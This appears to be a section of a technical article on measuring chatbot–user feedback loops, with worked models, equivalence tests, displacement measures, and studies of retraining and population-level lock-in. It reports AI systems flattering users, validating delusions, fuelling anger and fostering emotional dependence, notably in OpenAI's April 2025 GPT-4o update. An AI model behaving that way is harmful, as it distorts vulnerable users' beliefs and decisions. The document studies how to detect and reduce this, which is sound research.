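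A *withdrawal test* switches the fix off for a randomly chosen group of conversations and later switches it on again. Regrowth while the fix is off shows only that the level depended on the fix, not that the loop was merely damped. As in the earlier comparison of a halved drive and a cut gain, the two kinds of fix differ only after they are switched back on. The difference is large when the fix breaks the loop. Suppose the level has climbed to 7.4 in a loop with a drive of 2 and a gain of 0.8. One trip after the fix returns, the level is 2.4 if the fix cuts the gain to 0.05, but 6.3 if it cuts the drive to 0.42.

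A level that stays low after withdrawal isn't proof of a broken loop either. In the invented S-shaped loop with a drive of 25, a temporary fix that brings an escalated conversation below the threshold has a lasting effect, because the conversation then calms down by itself. The loop itself is unchanged, and a 40-point pulse would escalate the conversation again. The level might also stay low because users have learned to discount praise, which would be a real fall in gain. A pulse test can distinguish these two cases.

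### Filters, departures and upset users

A filter can weaken the loop or only hide its symptoms, depending on where it acts. If it removes half of the validation from each reply before the user reads it, it halves the chatbot-to-user path gain, and a loop gain of 0.8 falls to 0.4. If it acts only on the copy that goes to the monitor, it changes nothing for the user. It may also filter what the user sees but leave the original reply in the chatbot's context. The chatbot's earlier replies then still influence its later ones, and in the estimate from the 19 users' logs, that influence alone kept the eigenvalue at 0.82.

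Filters often act only above some limit. Suppose one caps the level at 50 in the loop with a drive of 2 and a gain of 0.8. Conversations that start at 20 and 30 come out at 18 and 26 after one trip around the loop, so the gain there is still 0.8. Conversations that start at 70 and 90 both come out at 50, so the gain there is zero. Because the loop is damped at the lower levels and broken at the higher ones, a researcher who reports one label without the range of levels tested will mislead readers.

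Users who leave can make a loop look weaker when nobody's gain has changed. Suppose, as in the earlier mix, that half the users have a gain of 0.9 and half have 0.3, and that each has a drive of 1. Their levels are 10 and 1.4, an average of 5.7, and a 10-point pulse leaves an average of 6 points after one trip around the loop. If the first half leave because the fix annoys them, the average level among those who remain is 1.4 and the pulse leaves only 3 points. The level, the pulse test and the recovery speed would all suggest a large cut in gain. To avoid this error, the researcher should analyze everyone in the group they were assigned to, follow as many leavers as possible, and report what the result would be if the leavers who couldn't be followed kept their old gain.

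Switching something off can also upset people, which changes what they write. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined 19 occasions on which companies removed, restricted or altered an AI companion. They analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, comparing the 90 days before each change with the 14 days after it, and used three other communities, including one about films, to account for general trends. When the change took effect, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds for stress by about 6%. The odds for suicidal expression rose by an estimated 11.5%, but the 95% interval includes no change. Stress then declined by about 0.4% a day relative to its earlier trend, which would erase most of the rise within the 14 days, but this estimate is also uncertain. The study is observational and measures what communities post, so it doesn't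 show how many individuals became ill.

A pulse travelling round a loop also produces a jump followed by a gradual decline. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o with GPT‑5, 27.2% of posts on r/ChatGPT contained at least one of three common complaints, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), and at least 30.5% of those posts involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. A monitor that counted emotional messages would have recorded a surge that had little to do with feedback. A withdrawal test therefore needs a comparison group whose chatbot changes just as noticeably, for instance in its tone, while the fix stays in place. The difference between the two groups is then a better estimate of the fix's effect.

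### Why "no significant response" isn't enough

If a researcher adds a 10-point pulse after the fix and finds no statistically significant excess after one trip around the loop, the loop may be broken, or the test may have been too small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that researchers often wrongly conclude from a nonsignificant result that an effect is absent. An *equivalence test* instead checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter.

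The researcher first chooses the smallest gain that would matter, say 0.2, then checks whether the confidence interval for the gain lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that the usual test at the 5% level corresponds to the 90% interval because it consists of two one-sided tests, one against each end of the range, each at the 5% level.

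Here are two invented tests with the same estimated gain. Conversations vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier pulse example.

| | 200 disturbed and 200 control runs | 800 disturbed and 800 control runs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 95% interval | −0.10 to 0.30 | 0.002 to 0.198 |
| Significantly different from zero? | No | Yes, barely |
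| 90% interval | −0.06 to 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Shown to be smaller than 0.2? | No | Yes |

The smaller test finds no significant response but can't rule out a gain of 0.26, so it doesn't show that the loop is broken. The larger test does show this by the chosen standard, even though it finds a significant response. A researcher who relied on significance alone would draw the opposite conclusion from each test.

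*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models used as graders, gives a quick way to judge how informative a nonsignificant result is. A test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. With 200 runs per group, that is a gain of 0.28, and the test would miss a true gain of 0.2 about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test at a bound of 0.2, researchers need about 430 runs per group if the true gain is zero. If the true gain is 0.1, they need about 1,240, because the true gain is closer to the bound.

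The bound on the gain should reflect how much amplification is acceptable. At a gain of 0.2, the loop raises the level that the drive would produce alone by 25%, since 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. At 0.1, it raises it by about 11%. A developer working on delusions might accept less amplification than one working on excessive praise for poems. The bound should also be chosen before seeing the data, because some bound will always be wide enough for the result to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* derives its bounds from its data, but uses them only to state which effects it can exclude, not to prove equivalence.

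*Replication of "null results"* (2023) recommends repeating the calculation with other bounds to see how much the conclusion depends on them. The p-value of an equivalence test is the larger of the two one-sided p-values. For the test with 800 runs per group, it is 0.023 at a bound of 0.2 but 0.16 at 0.15. The loop therefore counts as broken only if a gain close to 0.2 is acceptable.

A researcher concerned only about reinforcement needs to check just the upper bound. Checking the lower bound too is safer, because a gain of −0.5 would mean a strong correcting loop was at work, and its effects could disappear if the correction failed.

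Small gains can also add up. A disturbance might return through four routes: the transcript, stored memories, the user's notes and a friend who uses the same chatbot. If each route has a gain of 0.2 over the same period, the total is 0.8, even though each route could pass a separate equivalence test. The bound therefore has to apply to the whole loop, with all routes open.

### A spike and a second decay

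In *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, Wu, Yu and Yin (2026) hold that a spike followed by a second decay does not by itself establish that a system's underlying dynamics have changed. In one of their experiments, a language model revised an abstract repeatedly until its revisions became very small. They then gave it feedback about a specific weakness. The size of the next revision jumped, and later revisions shrank again.

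In the linear model, suppose a correction lowers the level by 10 points in a loop with a gain of 0.8. The level then recovers by 2, 1.6 and 1.3 points on the next three trips around the loop. This produces a spike followed by a decay, even though the gain stays at 0.8. The corrections that faded in simulated delusional conversations could have produced the same pattern without altering the loop.

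Wu and colleagues propose testing the rule by which the system moves from one state to the next. The researcher chooses a set of starting states and a smallest meaningful change in advance. The researcher then runs the system for one step from each state, many times before the intervention and many times after it, and calculates how far apart the two sets of results are. If the whole confidence interval for this distance lies above the chosen minimum, the rule has changed. If the whole interval lies below it, an equivalence test has ruled out a meaningful change. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. The paper's experiments don't include this test or any human users.

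With chatbots, the starting states could be prefilled conversations at several levels of conviction. But a change in the rule isn't necessarily a change in gain. The next table gives the level after one trip in three versions of the linear loop:

| | Starting from 20 | Starting from 60 | Difference divided by 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix (drive 2, gain 0.8) | 18 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Drive halved (drive 1, gain 0.8) | 17 | 49 | 0.8 |
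| Gain cut (drive 2, gain 0.6) | 14 | 38 | 0.6 |

Halving the drive lowers every result by 1 point. With enough runs, the proposed test would detect this as a changed rule, even though disturbances fade as slowly as before. To find a change in gain, the researcher has to compare results across starting levels. The method is still useful because the same conversations supply both comparisons.

### When the loop moves to another behaviour

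Suppose a chatbot validates users' grand theories and also encourages them to rely on it emotionally. Each behaviour has a drive of 1, each reinforces itself, and each feeds the other slightly. A developer retrains the chatbot to stop validating theories, and users start coming back for reassurance instead. These are the invented gains:

| | Before, from theories | Before, from reliance | After, from theories | After, from reliance |
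|---|---|---|---|---|
| To theories | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| To reliance | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

As before, the steady levels are (I − M)⁻¹ times the drives, where M is the matrix of gains. For two behaviours with gains a and d on themselves and b on each other, and a drive of 1 on each, this becomes:

level of theories = (1 − d + b) / D

level of reliance = (1 − a + b) / D

where D = (1 − a)(1 − d) − b². Before the retraining, D is 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.0025 = 0.1375, so the levels are 0.75/0.1375 = 5.5 and 0.25/0.1375 = 1.8. Afterwards, D is 0.7 × 0.22 − 0.0025 = 0.1515, and the levels are 0.27/0.1515 = 1.8 and 0.75/0.1515 = 5.0.

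Validation of theories has fallen by two thirds, but the total has fallen only from 7.3 to 6.7, and the largest eigenvalue of the matrix only from 0.805 to 0.785. A pulse test on theories alone would miss how little the loop has weakened, because only 3 points of a 10-point pulse return to theories after one trip, and half a point goes to reliance. The researcher also has to disturb reliance, where 7.8 of 10 points remain.

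If the retraining had left the self-reinforcement of reliance at 0.3, both levels would have settled at 1.5 and the eigenvalue would have fallen to 0.35. Reliance would then have improved slightly as a side effect of a fix aimed at something else.

Criminologists have a measure for such side effects, because police who concentrate on one neighbourhood may push crime into the next. Let R be the level of crime in the targeted area, D the level in the area to which crime might move, and C the level in a control area that neither change affects. With b for before and a for after, the *weighted displacement quotient* is:

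WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) / (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

When crime falls in the targeted area relative to the control, the quotient's denominator is negative. A positive quotient then means that crime also fell in the other area, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. A quotient between 0 and −1 means that part of the reduction reappeared as crime in the other area, and a quotient below −1 means that the extra crime there exceeds the reduction. For the chatbot, with a constant control, the quotient is 3.13/−3.67, or about −0.85, so about 85% of the improvement reappeared as emotional reliance.

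The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives a companion formula for the total net effect, which adds the change in both areas after adjusting for the control:

TNE = (Rb × Ca/Cb − Ra) + (Db × Ca/Cb − Da)

The net benefit here is small, at 3.67 − 3.13 = 0.54. For a chatbot, a random group of users who keep the old version would make a good control, provided they don't talk to users of the new one.

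Both formulas use levels, so they can't show whether the loop itself changed. The levels would also be 1.8 and 5.0 if the gains had stayed the same while the drive for theories fell to 0.11 and the drive for reliance rose to 3.4. The quotient would again be −0.85, but a 10-point pulse to reliance would leave 3 points after one trip around the loop, compared with 7.8 if the gain had changed. Adding the two behaviours together also assumes that a point of each does equal harm, which someone has to judge.

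### What happens when people move

Evidence from policing suggests that displacement, though plausible, is less common than critics often assume. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviews operations focused on particular places and concludes that displacement is "far from inevitable" and that a diffusion of benefits seems likelier. This finding may not carry over to chatbots, because users can change products more easily than burglars can change neighbourhoods.

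Online communities are a closer comparison. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. The researchers compared activity on Reddit in the 120 days before the move with activity on the new sites in the 120 days after. Average daily posts fell by 55% and 73%, respectively.

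The number of posts per user rose by 31% and 123%, mainly because the casual members had left. The researchers matched people who had the same username on both sites. Those people had already been unusually active on Reddit, and on average each posted less after moving, by about 43% in the Trump community and 31% in the other. The rise in posts per user therefore doesn't show that the bans inflamed the members who stayed. The least active quarter of the matched users did post more than before, and the most active quarter much less, but some of that change would have happened without a ban, because unusually quiet or busy periods seldom last.

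Among posts in the Trump community that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share rated severely toxic rose by 42% of its earlier average. The incel community showed no significant change. If posts about those targets had kept the same share of the total, the Trump community would have produced about 0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64 times as many severely toxic posts about them a day, a fall of about a third. So the overall level fell while the remaining conversation became harsher, and reporting only one of these changes would be misleading. The study didn't measure feedback, followed only one destination for each community, and could match only 20% and 13% of the new sites' users.

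OpenAI removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it when users protested, and retired it on 13 February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. But OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that developers would still be able to use it through the company's programming interface (API). *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, an October 2026 article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a campaigner who was still holding live video conversations with GPT‑4o eight months after its retirement. OpenAI planned to shut off the earliest API version on 23 October but keep others.

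Some users moved their companions to other platforms. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* (2026) found people recommending Anthropic's Claude and teaching each other how to move. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI retires ChatGPT-4o, leaving loyal users grappling with loss* describes a woman who continued on a platform she had built, though she found that her companion had changed. Users in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) discussed transferring a companion's "essence" between platforms, while others thought it could not be separated from the original platform.

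Something similar happened in China in July 2026, when at least two platforms removed companions that users had designed. According to 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), some users loaded chat histories of more than a million characters into programs on their own computers, where no company can monitor the conversation. Others gave up because they thought a companion would not be the same after a move.

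These accounts show that displacement happens, but not how often. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the largest study of the campaign to save GPT‑4o, collected 61,846 posts from X. Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. The share of people who switched could be higher, because those who had found a satisfactory replacement had less reason to post under a hashtag demanding the old model. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT‑4o, 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Posting peaked around the retirement and then declined, which could reflect acceptance, migration or fatigue.

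Surveys taken since the retirement are no more decisive. In April 2026, 36% of more than 1,200 psychologists told the American Psychological Association that patients had become dependent on a chatbot, according to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*. The article gives no figure from before the retirement. It also describes researchers who think chatbots draw people in by flattering them, mirroring their language and personalising replies. If they are right, a developer could reduce flattery, and mirroring and personalisation could then play a larger part in drawing people in.

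No published study seems to have followed the same users across products before and after GPT‑4o was withdrawn, so nobody can yet tell how many users' loops broke and how many moved to another product. A company that plans to retire a model could remove it a month earlier for a random half of its users. Volunteers in both halves could share their conversations with every chatbot they use and rate their beliefs and attachment on the same scales. Comparing the two halves would show the total effect of removing the model, including any displacement during that month, without keeping anyone on it longer than planned.

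### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with tests that are cheap and safe, since they can show that the later ones are unnecessary.

1. Before the fix goes live, write down the bound on the gain, the conversation levels to test, and the other behaviours and products to watch. Decide how to count people who leave.
2. Check the true level by having people rate a random sample of the replies that users actually received. If bad replies are as common as ever and only the monitor's count has fallen, the fix has hidden them.
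3. Run the old and new chatbots side by side on prefilled conversations at several levels of conviction. If the difference between their replies to doubtful and convinced users hasn't narrowed, the fix probably hasn't weakened the user-to-chatbot path. The loop could still have weakened through the chatbot's self-influence or the way people respond.
4. Let the loop run and add pulses, first with simulated users and then, for real ones, with small random variations among acceptable replies. Follow the excess for several trips and apply the equivalence test. A gain above the bound means a damped loop, and an interval that crosses the bound means more data.
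5. If the targeted behaviour passes, disturb the other behaviours on the list and add up the levels across products. Only a loop that also passes here should count as broken. This has to come before any announcement, because displacement looks most like success when nobody has checked elsewhere.
6. Leave withdrawal until last, since it deliberately removes a protection. Simulated users can show how the level regrows and how fast it falls when the fix returns. With real users, accidental outages may supply some of the same information, and a developer who already has a clear answer from the pulses has little reason to switch off a fix that is keeping people safe.

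## What if the loop runs through retraining or a whole population?

A disturbance can also return through the next version of the chatbot, because developers train new models partly on users' ratings. Each cycle of this slower loop takes weeks or months.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes part of one such trip around the loop. OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, which score the model's replies in different ways. For an update to GPT‑4o on 25 April, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

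Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings, which made a good result more likely. The automated tests also looked good, though none of the checks before launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began restoring the previous version three days later.

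The episode is good evidence that ratings can shape a model, but not that the loop is complete. If people have always preferred agreeable replies by the same margin, training on their ratings is a drive that pushes every new model in the same direction. It becomes feedback only if a more flattering model makes people reward flattery more, or attracts users who do. OpenAI withdrew the update before the ratings of flattered users could train a successor. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

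A developer could measure that missing path by giving one random group a slightly warmer model for a month and another group a cooler one, then asking both to rate the same pairs of replies. If the first group prefers the flattering replies by a wider margin, the path is positive. The result isn't obvious, because in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, warm chatbots lost most of their lead in engagement even as people grew more attached to them.

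### Which conversations users reward

In the Anthropic-led study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude, meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million ordinary conversations. In a set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

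Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted. Many of those users said they regretted it. Developers can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to detect harm that users notice, but ratings are least useful for the loop that reinforces delusions, because a user who has come to believe something false usually doesn't know it.

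These figures don't give a path gain. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more sceptical reply. A bad rating signal also has to pass through training before it can affect the next model. Sharma and colleagues tested this step with a preference model, which predicts how good a reply is and supplies the reward during training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing the replies that a standard preference model scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. That preference model had been trained to value honesty and harmlessness, which may have weakened the path from users' approval to the next model. But the prompts were artificial, the grader was noisy, and choosing among 32 replies applies less pressure than a full training run.

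Among the rated conversations, the share with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A retraining loop could produce such a rise, but there are other possible explanations. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. If the new models alone had caused the rise, it should have been sudden, but it was gradual.

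### Why an A/B test misses the returning effect

Suppose each trip around the earlier loop, with its drive of 2 and gain of 0.8, is one retraining. The developer gives a fix to half of the users but keeps retraining one underlying model on everyone's ratings. After each retraining, 0.8 times the average level across the two groups carries over to both versions.

Suppose the fix halves the drive from 2 to 1. The average drive across the two groups is then 1.5, so the average level p settles where p = 1.5 + 0.8p, which is 7.5. Both groups inherit 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 from the shared model. Adding each group's own drive gives levels of 8 with the old version and 7 with the new one. The inherited 6 cancels when the analyst subtracts one level from the other, so the fix appears to lower the level by 1 point. Launching it to everyone would lower the level by 5 points, from 10 to 5.

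The figures below are calculated from this model. In the last row, a fix makes the new version inherit only 0.6 times the average.

| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version used by everyone, either fix | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A/B test with shared retraining, drive halved | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| A/B test with shared retraining, gain cut | 7.3 | 6 | 1.3 |

Harmful changes also look smaller than they are. An update that raised the drive from 2 to 3 would look 1 point worse in the test but be 5 points worse after a full launch. Many tests end before the next retraining, so they measure none of the effect that returns through it.

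Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this interference in a large recommendation service. The service had randomly chosen a quarter of countries to receive more recommendations of newly published content. People in the other countries kept the old algorithm but also began to engage more with new content, especially where their tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries. The likely reason is that the shared system learned from viewers in the treated countries which new items were worth recommending. The analysis compares countries before and during the experiment, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

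Interference can even make the worse version win. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) examines an algorithm that always recommends whatever has done best so far. Alone, it can get stuck on a poor item after an unlucky start. If it shares data with an algorithm that experiments, it can use the results without losing performance to experiments of its own, and can score higher in the test. Li and colleagues suggest tracking overall performance as the company moves more users to the apparent winner. If performance falls, the apparent winner is probably the worse version.

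A developer can also measure the retraining gain by raising the new version's share of users in stages. In the example with the halved drive, when 5% of users have the new version, the average level is 9.75 across all users and 9.8 among users of the old version. At a 50% share, the averages are 7.5 and 8. The old version hasn't changed, so its users' level fell by 1.8 only because the average that feeds the shared model fell by 2.25. Dividing 1.8 by 2.25 gives the gain, 0.8. This works only if the developer lets several retrainings pass at each stage and nothing else changes the level among users of the old version.

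### Keeping the versions apart

The most direct remedy is to train each version only on ratings from its own users, so that each keeps its own feedback loop and neither affects the other. But a version with 5% of the users gets 5% of the ratings, and may do worse for that reason alone. Brennan and colleagues describe keeping the comparison fair by using two equally small groups and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. The developer still has to train and store two models, and each may do worse than it would with everyone's data. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, warn that a short test can still mislead because the existing system has already shaped the data on which a company evaluates a new one.

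*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tests partial sharing, a compromise between full sharing and full separation of data, in online advertising, where a model learns only from the auctions it wins. The new model learned from the old model's records only when the new model would have ranked the same advertisement highly and bid nearly as much. In a live system, this kept measures such as click rates closer to those of an interference-free reference model than either full sharing or full separation did. The best filter setting varied. A chatbot developer could similarly use a rating of the old version's reply only if the new version might well have given a similar reply.

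Randomising by cluster means assigning whole groups, such as countries, to one version. It helps with recommendation systems because people in one country mostly watch the same things, so what the system learns from them mainly affects others in that country. The estimates are less precise because there are far fewer countries than users, and some influence still crosses borders. A chatbot that learns general behaviour from everyone's ratings applies it to users everywhere, so randomising countries would help little unless each group of countries also had its own retrained model.

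The developer can also switch everyone between the two versions over time. This provides plenty of data on both versions, but the first version's effects carry over into the second version's period, and seasons and news change what people ask about. With a retraining gain of 0.8, about a tenth of the gap between the old and new levels remains after ten retrainings. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, so at that pace each switch would take about two years to settle. Exposing every user to an unproven version for that long would also be hard to justify.

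### When repeated retraining settles down

Researchers have studied this kind of loop since before chatbots became popular. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the result. If θ stands for the model's parameters and G(θ) for those that the next retraining produces, then for any two models:

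distance from G(θ) to G(θ′) ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance from θ to θ′

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. β and γ describe the loss, the error that training minimises. β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or parameters change by one unit, and γ is the loss's minimum upward curvature. If we treat the gap between two models as the disturbance, εβ/γ is an upper limit on the loop gain of retraining. When this limit is below 1, repeated retraining converges on one stable model. When it is 1 or more, retraining may or may not converge.

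One of the paper's examples reduces to the linear model. An outcome has probability ½ + (μ + εθ)X, where X is either 1 or −1 and θ is the strength of the current model's prediction. Retraining gives:

θ(t+1) = εθ(t) + μ

The drive is μ and the gain is ε, so the model settles at μ/(1 − ε), which is about 0.27 when μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues also calculate which model would have the smallest error once people have reacted to it, and get μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4. Stronger predictions push the outcome towards certainty, which makes it easier to predict. A developer who allowed for the model's influence on people but cared only about accuracy would therefore choose to influence them more.

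The condition can't simply be applied to a chatbot because it needs a loss that curves upwards everywhere, which neural networks generally lack. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the assumptions fails. Convergence can also be undesirable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the largest error.

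Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that learn from their own output. Suppose people use an image tagger to label some of their photos, and the developer later collects those labels as training data. If each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, the bias can never grow beyond:

δ (m + k)/m

where δ is the most bias that the model adds to what was already in its training data. The model's share of the new examples, k/(m + k), acts as the loop gain g, and the formula is the same as δ/(1 − g). With 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels per round, g is 0.8, so a δ of 2 points can grow to at most 10.

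The size of δ depends on how the model's answers are selected. If two thirds of the women in ambiguous hospital photos are nurses and the rest are doctors, a model that always outputs the most likely label will label all of them "nurse". After it has labelled as many new photos as there were old ones, 83% of the old and new labels combined are "nurse". A model that outputs "nurse" two thirds of the time keeps the share at 67%. In experiments, gender bias in labelled images grew rapidly, while text generators that sampled their words stayed more stable than those that searched for the most likely continuation.

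The bound assumes that the model doesn't change how people label new photos. In a loop with chatbot users, the human ratings shift too, and the bound no longer holds. A later paper, *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025), drops this assumption and analyses a model in which people's tastes move towards what is recommended to them. In that model, algorithms that stick more closely to what has already worked can polarise a population.

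### A loop through many people

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models one AI and N − 1 users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy observations and consults the AI, which forms its view from what all the users believe. The AI weights each user's stated confidence by λ₁, and each user weights the AI's by λ₂. Users treat the AI as an independent source, although its answer already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence again in every round.

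If the AI's confidence rises by one unit, each user's rises by λ₂, and the AI takes back λ₁ times that from each of them. The loop gain is therefore:

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

and the threshold is 1, as usual. (The spectral radius of the paper's matrix is the square root of this.) Below the threshold, fresh observations eventually outweigh the repeated evidence and everyone converges on the truth. Above it, the repeated evidence grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so early errors never wash out. The group becomes certain of a false value.

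A loop can be too weak to detect in any one person and still sustain itself across a population. With 100 users, N is 101, and weights of 0.1 each put the loop exactly at the threshold. Weights of 0.11 give a gain of 1.21. A researcher who tested a single user would calculate a gain of 0.11 × 0.11, or about 0.012, and conclude that the loop was harmless.

Having more users doesn't necessarily make the loop stronger. Qiu and colleagues note that people trust each member of a large group less. If the AI divides a fixed total weight of 1 among its users, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the gain is λ₂, however many users there are. Whether a real chatbot is above the threshold therefore depends on how training combines millions of opinions, which nobody has measured. The model also leaves out conversations between users and anything the AI learns from other sources.

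Qiu and colleagues looked for traces of such a loop in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. On three dates the site switched to a newer version of GPT‑3.5 or GPT‑4, and each time the trend in diversity turned downwards. Most slow influences on users wouldn't change direction on exactly those days, so they are unlikely to explain the result.

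The drops in diversity have other possible explanations. A new version might steer people towards fewer subjects because of its style or abilities, even if it had learned nothing from users. The chatbot would then be influencing users without a loop. Users may also have moved some kinds of work from one model to another. Over the whole period, diversity on these subjects fell among GPT‑4 conversations but rose among those with GPT‑3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six of their measures indicated a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A developer could test the loop directly by training two versions that differ only in whether they are trained on recent user data, and assigning them to users at random.

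### Measuring one path from outside

Outside researchers can change what a company's users see, even though they can't retrain its model. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that randomly rearranged Google and Bing results before the page appeared. More than 80 volunteers used it for five months and made about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place cut clicks on it by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. The researchers needed no help from either company and never stored what people searched for.

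This experiment measures how ranking affects clicks. If the search engine learns from clicks without correcting for position, a demoted page will look less relevant at the next retraining, but the experiment doesn't measure that effect. It also assumes that rearranging a results page doesn't change how the person behaves in later searches, so it isn't designed to detect a slow change in habits.

An extension for chatbots could remove the opening praise from a random half of replies and compare what users write next and how they rate the conversation. To detect gradual changes, it would have to keep each user in one condition for weeks instead of randomising each reply. Qiu and colleagues suggest a similar extension for studying their hypothesis. Such an extension would work on any company's chatbot, but only the company could find out how much the ratings change its next model.
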